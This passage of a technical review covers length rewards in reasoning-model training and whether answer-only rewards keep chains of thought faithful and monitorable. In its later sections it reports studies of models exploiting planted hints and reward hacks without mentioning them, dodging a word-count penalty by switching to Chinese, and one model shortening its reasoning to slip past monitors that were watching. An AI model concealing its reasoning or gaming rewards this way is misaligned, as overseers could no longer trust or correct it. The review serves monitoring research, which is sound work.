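C earns no bonus for being short because the model could then collect reward by giving up quickly. With the bonus and a weight of 1, C's short wrong answer would earn a total of 0.5, the same as B's long correct answer.

All the tokens of a trace share the length reward, so this update penalizes D's sound opening more than C's wrong one. Over many samples, the penalty falls on the choices that make traces longer, such as starting a detour or making a useful check. In a group with this range of lengths, 200 extra tokens lower a correct trace's reward by about 0.13. If D's check raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 4/5, as assumed earlier, the expected gain roughly equals the length penalty. With a larger weight on the length reward, training would tend to remove the check.

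Even if wrong answers get no bonus for being short, training can still favor short failures on questions the model always gets wrong. If all four traces had failed, their length rewards would be 0, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the short failures would get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, however small the length reward's weight. A short failure would then get the same advantage as a right answer does in the original group. Moonshot's own update subtracts the mean without this division, so a small weight has a small effect.

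*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports that accuracy can collapse when training rewards brevity and filters groups of traces by their total score. DAPO's training code discards groups whose traces all have the same score and samples replacements. When the score includes more than correctness, groups of wrong answers usually stay in because their scores still differ. In one such run on school-level word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% within 40 steps, and its average response shrank from 266 tokens to 14. When the code filtered on correctness alone, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%, but responses grew from 271 to 310 tokens. Filtering on correctness also discards groups in which every answer is right, where pressure to be brief would do the least harm.

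Moonshot found in early tests that the length penalty could slow learning at the start, so it first trained without the penalty and then applied it at a constant strength.

### The hidden penalty in a length limit

Even a reward for correctness alone penalizes length if generation stops at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit in the divisors example were 300 tokens. B would stop at the end of its detour, before multiplying, and score 0. Its GRPO advantage would fall from +1 to −0.58, the same as C's, although everything in it was true.

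*DAPO* describes penalties for exceeding a length limit as noise, because they can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. That holds if the aim is sound reasoning, but the penalty is accurate if the aim is a right answer within the limit, and some developers use it deliberately. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats a hard cut-off as a special case of a length reward. Its example is ThinkPrune, which lowers the limit from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048. A hard cut-off gives no extra reward for shortening traces that are already under the limit.

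Developers who want to avoid the penalty can leave unfinished traces out of the loss, a method called overlong filtering. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) excludes these traces from both the sum and the token count. B and D would then have no direct effect on the update. When the DAPO team added filtering to plain GRPO, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable.

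The drawback is that a model which rambles past the limit pays nothing for it. DAPO's gentler alternative, soft overlong punishment, starts before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & T \le L - B \\ \dfrac{(L - B) - T}{B} & L - B < T \le L \\ -1 & T > L \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the length limit, 20,480 tokens in DAPO's runs, and $B$ is a buffer covering the last 4,096 of those tokens. Before the penalty, DAPO scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the buffer, gets 0.5. A right answer at the very end of the buffer gets 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, though the test had only 30 questions.

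*VL Norm* (2025) found neither filtering nor the soft penalty effective for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Countdown number puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because it left overlong ones unpenalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest, which the paper says limited exploration and performance. The best remedy therefore seems to depend on whether the task needs long traces.

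Developers still differ on how to treat overlong traces. *ReSPO* (2026) applies DAPO's soft penalty from 4,096 tokens in runs with a 30-billion-parameter model. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives unfinished traces a reward of −1, lower than the reward for wrong answers. Moonshot's system can save an unfinished trace and let the model continue it in the next training iteration.

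### Training to a target length

A user may want a quick answer to one question and a careful one to another. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and trained the model to meet it. Their first reward, L1-Exact, subtracts a penalty for missing the target $n$ in either direction:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - T|$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.0003$, missing the target by 3,333 tokens costs as much as getting the answer wrong. The second reward, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

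$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - T) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With the same $\alpha$ in both formulas, the four traces would get these rewards.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact, target 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.09 |
| L1-Exact, target 400 | 0.91 | 1 | −0.09 | 0 |
| L1-Max, maximum 400 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With a target of 400 tokens, L1-Exact gives B a higher reward than A, so it rewards padding. L1-Max always gives the shorter correct answer a higher reward. It multiplies the length term by correctness, so every wrong answer gets zero, and when all the answers in a group are wrong, the reward doesn't favor the shorter ones.

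Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 700 steps to produce L1-Exact, then for 120 more to produce L1-Max. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, a method that cuts the trace off or inserts "Wait" to reach a set length. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, while L1-Max matched that model. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the length doubled.

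On mathematics, average length was within about 3% of the target. Individual traces missed by more, some too long and others too short, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 18%. On other subjects, the average was off by 20% to 40%.

The South Korean company Naver also used this method to train a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps of training with L1-Exact and 100 with L1-Max, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

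### Charging some steps more than others

Several methods are designed to penalize text the model doesn't need. *Towards Flash Thinking* applies its length term only to correct answers, and mainly to easy questions. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the target length at the median for the group's correct answers, which is 250 tokens for A and B. B exceeds this by 60%, and the method puts most of the resulting penalty on the steps it rates least important. If the ratings are good, the penalty falls mostly on the detour rather than the factorization.

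*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) varies the length penalty by type of step. It starts from a method that already penalizes individual tokens for length. A small text classifier labels each passage as reasoning, calculation or revision. Training then cuts the penalty by 10% for passages labelled only as reasoning and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly.

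On 1,379 mathematics and science questions, average trace length fell from 7,188 to 6,963 tokens and accuracy stayed at 62.1%. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. The drop in length is odd because the method mostly weakens penalties. One possible reason is that rewards are normalized within each group, so changing the reward for one passage also shifts the advantages of other traces.

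### Accuracy and tokens saved

Moonshot's results suggest that shortening traces lowers accuracy most on hard problems. After ordinary training, the company ran a second phase with the length reward and a much lower length limit. The resulting short-trace model scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the long-trace model. On the 2024 examination, it scored 60.8% with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-trace model scored 77.5%.

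A length term without a lower limit can also reduce accuracy. In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with and without a reward for brevity, and averaged three runs of each. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Model size | Without length term | With length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 47.8 |
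| DAPO | 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 7 billion | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| DAPO | 7 billion | 65.7 | 65.5 |

Yi and colleagues blame the noise that varying lengths add to the reward. Their formula may also be at fault. It keeps every reward between 0.5 and 1, so if it applies to wrong answers as printed, a wrong answer gets 0.5, the same as a right answer as long as B. (The length term did help their own method, in which the model completes saved openings of earlier traces.)

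Other recent work reports much shorter traces with no loss of accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 61.9% accuracy with 6,252 tokens to 68.3% with 2,313. A 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 40.7% with 5,890 tokens to 42.3% with 2,023. Two training-free methods also shortened the smaller model's traces, but its accuracy fell to 16.0% and 10.3%. Shorter traces can raise a score simply because more of them finish within the test's length limit, so a gain in accuracy doesn't always mean better reasoning.

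The details of the length penalty may matter less than the rest of the training recipe. *DLER* (2025) penalizes length only with a hard cut-off, but it also normalizes rewards over the whole batch, raises the clipping limit and removes questions that give no useful contrast. The full recipe used fewer tokens on the 2024 examination than batch-wide reward normalization alone, and it recovered the lost accuracy.

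### What disappears from the trace

Exact repetition seems to account for little of the saving, though it would be the easiest text to cut. When Chen and colleagues raised the penalty by 10% for repeated sentences only, average length barely changed, from 7,188 to 7,178 tokens. This test is weak because the increase was small and the rule misses repetition in different words.

Checking does become rarer in shorter traces. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about half as frequent, relative to length, in L1's 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token ones. Some of the lost checks were probably unnecessary. Uesato and colleagues had people mark reasoning steps for errors when they studied outcome training. Aggarwal and Welleck, Moonshot, and Chen and colleagues didn't do this for their shortened traces, so their accuracy figures don't show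 whether shorter traces contain more or fewer false steps.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training models to reason more briefly makes their stated reasons less faithful, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using ThinkPrune, Kimi's length reward, and L1-Exact at three budgets, for 15 combinations of model and training setup.

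They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps other models predict the model's answer to a similar question. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the trace and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For example, predictors that improve from 70% to 79% give a score of 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened the traces of Olmo3-7B by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

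The losses came mainly from the trained models answering less consistently when asked the same question again. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, its traces still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, and its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A trace can't make an erratic model predictable, so much of the measured loss reflects a change in the model's decisions rather than reasons missing from its traces. Some traces also became less informative. When the similar question changed the model's answer, the shortened traces misled predictors more than the originals had in 10 of the 15 combinations.

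To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt and had another model judge from the trace alone whether the cue had influenced the answer. When the cue was a user's opinion or preference, monitoring worked nearly as well on traces up to 70% shorter, possibly because stating such an influence takes only a sentence.

Results were worse on 150 medical questions that included a cue towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured it. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on a monitorability scale from 0 to 1, but all three models with L1's 512-token budget lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had compressed a model's traces than on their final length.

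The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the cue, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored it rose from 6% to 40%. Among Qwen3-4B's answers that followed the cue, the share that mentioned it but presented it as confirming a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A reader of these traces would see medical reasons for the answer and have no reason to suspect that the cue had influenced it.

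These tests don't cover agents that use tools on long tasks, and the few earlier studies disagree. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some of their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because a simple word counter relies on spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks.

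## Whether answer-only rewards produce faithful reasoning

A length penalty acts directly on the trace, whereas an answer-only reward doesn't depend on how the trace is written. Researchers disagree about whether this keeps traces faithful or lets them degrade.

### Necessary text and optional text

One reason for optimism is that a reward that ignores the trace can't directly teach the model to make the trace look good. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a safety card that describes a small Google training run consistent with this. When the traces were hidden from the grader, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training.

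The argument's other premise is that hard problems force a model to work in writing. These models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps they can carry out before writing something down. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, where a reader can follow it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simple case by training a small model to find the end of a chain of linked points, with a reward that depends only on the last token. It proves that this leads to step-by-step reasoning if the training data are suitable. The task contains no hint that the model could copy instead of working out the answer.

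The pessimistic argument is that answer-only rewards give the model no incentive to state its real reason. Suppose the prompt for the divisors question again contains a stray "24" from the answer key, and two traces copy it. Both get a reward of 1, though only one mentions the line. On average, the reward neither encourages nor discourages the mention, so its frequency can drift or change along with another habit that does affect the reward.

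Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of a trace. If the model can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps, training should preserve those steps. But it should do little to preserve mentions of influences that require no working, such as a hint or a user's opinion. Unfortunately, people who monitor traces often care most about these influences. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, recommended investing in monitoring but warned that it may be fragile.

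### Correct steps and faithful steps

A trace can be correct without being faithful. If the model copies "24" from the answer key and then writes a correct factorization, every step is true but none produced the answer. Trace C could be the opposite case, a wrong factorization that led the model to answer 18.

The best-known defence of answer-only training concerns correctness. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning under two assumptions. Let $p$ be the share of traces with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such a trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a trace with flawed reasoning does. The theorem assumes that $\alpha > \beta$ and that groups are large. The average advantages are then

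$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.72 and flawed reasoning −0.48.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that $\alpha > \beta$. If the prompts leak the answer and copying it always succeeds, $\beta$ is 1, and the same formulas give −0.31 for correct reasoning and +0.20 for flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

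Wen and colleagues ran experiments to explain a pattern in Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled traces reaches the right answer. Reinforcement learning raises this chance for a single attempt, but the untrained model often catches up when given many attempts. One explanation is that training only makes existing reasoning more frequent. The researchers suspect instead that the untrained model often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. This is plausible for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where 1,024 random guesses among the 1,000 possible answers would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

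They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by DAPO's recipe, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each trace several times. On the 2024 and 2025 examinations, the trained model kept a clear lead at every $K$ up to 1,024. The effect was less apparent on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

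The team also repeated DAPO's training and tracked the share of right answers that came with correct reasoning. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little to correct these flaws, because every advantage is zero when every answer in a group is right.

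These results are consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model trained on its own right answers made more false steps than one trained on human solutions, because a model can improve on its earlier self and still reason less soundly than the one trained on human solutions. The main weakness of Wen and colleagues' evidence is the judge. They checked some of its verdicts by hand, but they counted reasoning as correct only if it was complete as well as accurate. The judge may fail a solution that skips steps, so part of the trained model's lead could come from writing out more steps.

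Some papers use "faithful" to mean "correct". *FaithRL* (2026) has a language model compare each sentence of a trace with a reference solution, and calls the sentences that pass faithful. Its step-level training raised the share of these sentences from 51.4% to 82.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The comparison does not show what caused the model's answer.

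### Whether the answer depends on the trace

One way to test for a causal role is to cut the trace short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stop a trace after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer at once. They compare $p_k$, the probability it then gives to its original answer, with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

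$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. If the model gives 24 a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and that probability stays the same throughout the trace, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

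A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle lowered CIR on 19 and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 kinds, which suggests the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

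To test whether the model needed the reasoning, the team trained it again to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, the directly trained model was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the others, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that answer-only training supports reasoning only where the answer depends on it.

Puzzles with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. For eight puzzles where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers repeated the answer-only training after first training the model to imitate 64 traces by OpenAI's o3-mini. CIR then reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. A shortage of good traces to reinforce therefore seems to explain part of the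 decline.

Neither measure establishes faithfulness. A model that copies "24" into the end of its trace and then repeats it as its answer could have a high CIR, because the answer becomes likely only once the number appears. A model could also have a low CIR and still accurately explain a calculation it did without writing it out. Cutting a trace mid-thought also puts the model in a situation it rarely encounters in training. SR has a different flaw, because a trace that only restates the question lets the outside model solve it unaided. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fixed this with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question.

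*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise reward while traces continue to understate the use of shortcuts. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Han and colleagues found that answer-only training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points with no loss of accuracy.

### Hints and learned reward hacks

The most direct way to test whether a trace gives the real reason for an answer is to plant a known reason in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata and an answer the model had supposedly obtained without authorization. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether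 the trace mentioned relying on the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces without a mention of the hint were longer on average than traces with one, and often contained long arguments for the suggested answer.

The team then tracked how often an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints during answer-only training on mathematics and programming. The rate first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and by 41% on a harder set, then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively. Training on problems that need written reasoning seems to have made traces more informative in general, but only up to a point.

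In a separate experiment, the researchers built six training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and they rewarded models for giving that answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so pressure to conceal the hack can't explain why the models rarely mentioned the hint. They could exploit it without writing out any reasoning.

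Models also mentioned the hints less often on the harder questions. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that difficult problems force models to write out their reasoning, because a hint removes the need to solve the problem and saves the most work when the problem is hard. Such tests therefore show how well traces reveal shortcuts, but they may be of little use for judging how well traces reveal a long plan that the model has to work out in writing.

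Chance can make faithful traces look unfaithful in these tests. Suppose a model picks option B 30% of the time without a hint and 35% of the time with a hint towards B. About 30 of every 35 answers that match the hint would have occurred anyway, so even perfectly faithful traces would credit the hint in only about 14% of these cases. The Anthropic team adjusted for random changes of answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter that makes such estimates more robust when noise dominates them.

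### Gains and losses during training

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined when the early improvement appears. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. Each run used mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks, or a mixture of these.

They had another model read each trace and judge whether an intervention, usually a hint, had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every trace scores 0, and one that flags half of them at random scores 0.25. The table shows the average change in this score on science, code and general questions.

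| Training questions | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Scores rise early and then stagnate, as in Anthropic's results. However, the first column uses the best score in the first 300 steps, and the second measures progress from that peak. If scores fluctuate, choosing the peak inflates the early gain and understates the later one.

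Monitorability depended heavily on the choice of training questions. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. By contrast, another 600 steps of instruction following after mixed training raised its best overall monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64. Instruction-following tasks often impose several constraints at once, and the researchers suggest that learning to satisfy them makes reasoning easier to monitor.

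Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. The sign of their correlation varied across subjects and between the two models. Training on very hard questions barely improved monitorability, and allowing longer traces during training sometimes reduced the monitorability gain even as it improved performance.

Xiong and colleagues linked the gains mainly to lower entropy and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that answers depended more on the reasoning after training. A model with lower entropy answers more consistently, which makes the effect of a hint easier to identify. A rising faithfulness score may therefore reflect more consistent answers as much as more faithful reasoning. Conversely, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when length training made models erratic, their measured faithfulness fell.

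### Trace length and the scale of training

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) extended the measurements to frontier models with three types of test. Intervention tests change the prompt, as in the hint studies. Process tests use problems with known solution methods, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. Outcome-property tests require the monitor to predict a feature of the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

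Reading the trace worked better for monitoring than reading only the model's actions, and the models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't substantially reduce monitorability. A developer could get the same performance from a smaller model that thought for longer, and its traces would be easier to monitor, but this would take more computation.

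This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that Claude's less faithful traces were longer, because the two results come from different comparisons. OpenAI mainly compared settings that make a model think more or less on the same tasks. Anthropic compared traces under one setting, where a model may write more because it is arguing for an answer it didn't work out. OpenAI's result also doesn't imply that padding a model's traces would make it more honest.

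A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the trace. The score can rise with no change in the traces if the monitor gets better at guessing from the question that a hint would tempt the model. Process tests have a further weakness, because a trace can describe a valid method the model did not use.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

The reassuring results about training scale are from 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports that Astra's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' traces. When the prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately while misbehaving, and occasionally escaped detection by monitors that saw only the trace. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably.

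Even so, Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write out. In one test, it had to solve unrelated mathematics problems while doing its assigned tasks, without alerting a monitor. It solved the problems, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics found its working every time.

However, models can now do more tasks without written working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this with mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. OpenAI's system card included an earlier version of the estimate, with a warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in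 training.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test covers only explicit instructions, so it doesn't measure how often models leave content out unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

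OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. It separates four possible causes and measures their effects on two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor.

| Stage or choice | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining to lower perplexity | More reasoning without written steps |
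| Some changes of architecture | More reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over what the trace contains |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over what the trace contains |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so this cause is hard to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. The evidence is largely correlational, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

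The role of architecture is more contentious. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's improved performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model writes the next token, so the model can take more steps without writing them down. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agreed that monitoring was becoming harder but denied that architecture was the cause. He said that the longest chain of sequential computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was at most twice as long as GPT-4's.

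That limits how much recurrent depth can have increased hidden reasoning. It doesn't show that adding recurrent depth was harmless, because a model can also learn to do more with each layer. OpenAI's study, two months later, found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without written steps, though its summary doesn't attribute any of Astra's decline to them.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had less control over their traces after more reinforcement learning, but by November its researchers had found that reinforcement learning can increase control. According to the system card, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 60.9% for Astra. These models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the figures alone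 can't show what caused the increase.

Capability alone is unlikely to explain the increase in control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls its traces better than any current model, and that weaker Gemini models also do better than OpenAI's. Developers' training methods must therefore matter too. One possible cause is direct training pressure on the trace, including accidental pressure.

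OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can omit a topic on request may never omit it unprompted. These abilities are better evidence of how far developers can rely on a model needing to write out its reasoning. If a harmful action takes planning that a model can't do without writing, answer-only training favors keeping the plan in the trace. As pretraining and architecture improve, fewer actions require a written plan, even if the reward stays the same.

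Developers may be able to compensate by training for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less monitorable during earlier training. But a trace can predict an output very well without giving the reason for it, for example if it contains only the answer "24".

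## Readability of traces when only the answer is graded

A trace is of little use to a person who can't follow it, even if it contains the model's real reasons. In several models trained mainly on answer-only rewards, the traces have moved away from ordinary prose.

### Mixed languages, clipped notes and odd words

*DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability among the faults of R1-Zero, whose traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its base model's training data. *Magistral* (2025) reports that outputs from Mistral's early runs on mathematics and code also often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, though they remained coherent.

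Models also drop words. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines how DeepSeek-V3.2 solves long puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Early in a trace, the model writes nearly complete sentences. Later it leaves out verbs and the spaces after commas, shortens "Dog" to "Dg", and occasionally inserts a Chinese phrase such as 至少 ("at least").

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced the strangest vocabulary, including strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on the essay cite a study by Schoen and colleagues in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in traces as in ordinary web text.

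Some familiar words also took on new meanings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be checking or scoring its work from outside the task. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

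### Rewards for a consistent language

To reduce language mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek added this language score directly to the rest of the reward. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer to an English question gets 2 if the trace is all in English and 1.9 if it is 90% English. A wrong answer with an all-English trace gets 1, the same as a right answer with an all-Chinese trace.

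The reward can have a strong effect even when the traces' English shares differ only slightly. If all four traces in a group are right, and their English shares are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the divisors example, right answers also got +1 and wrong answers −1.

Mistral's version can't outweigh correctness in this way. A program removes formulas and code from the question, the trace and the answer, a classifier labels the language of each, and the model gets a bonus of 0.1 if all three labels match. Before any length penalty, a well-formatted wrong answer in the right language gets 0.2 and a right answer in the wrong language gets 1.0. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. *Think Natively* (2025) uses a stricter rule for its multilingual model, M-Thinker, which gets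 a penalty of 1 unless a language detector finds only the question's language.

Suppose the question and the final answer are in English, and the trace is 90% English and 10% Chinese.

| Model | Language reward |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.9 |
| Magistral | +0.1, if the classifier labels the trace as English |
| M-Thinker | −1, if the detector notices the Chinese |

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and coding scores slightly lower. Mistral reports that its own changes maintained performance on reasoning tasks.

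The full R1 model shows a larger loss, but at a different point in training. DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate thousands of readable, conversational traces, then applied reinforcement learning with the language reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for each stage.

| Stage | 2024 mathematics examination (%) | Graduate-level science (%) | Codeforces rating |
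|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 |
| After imitating readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 |

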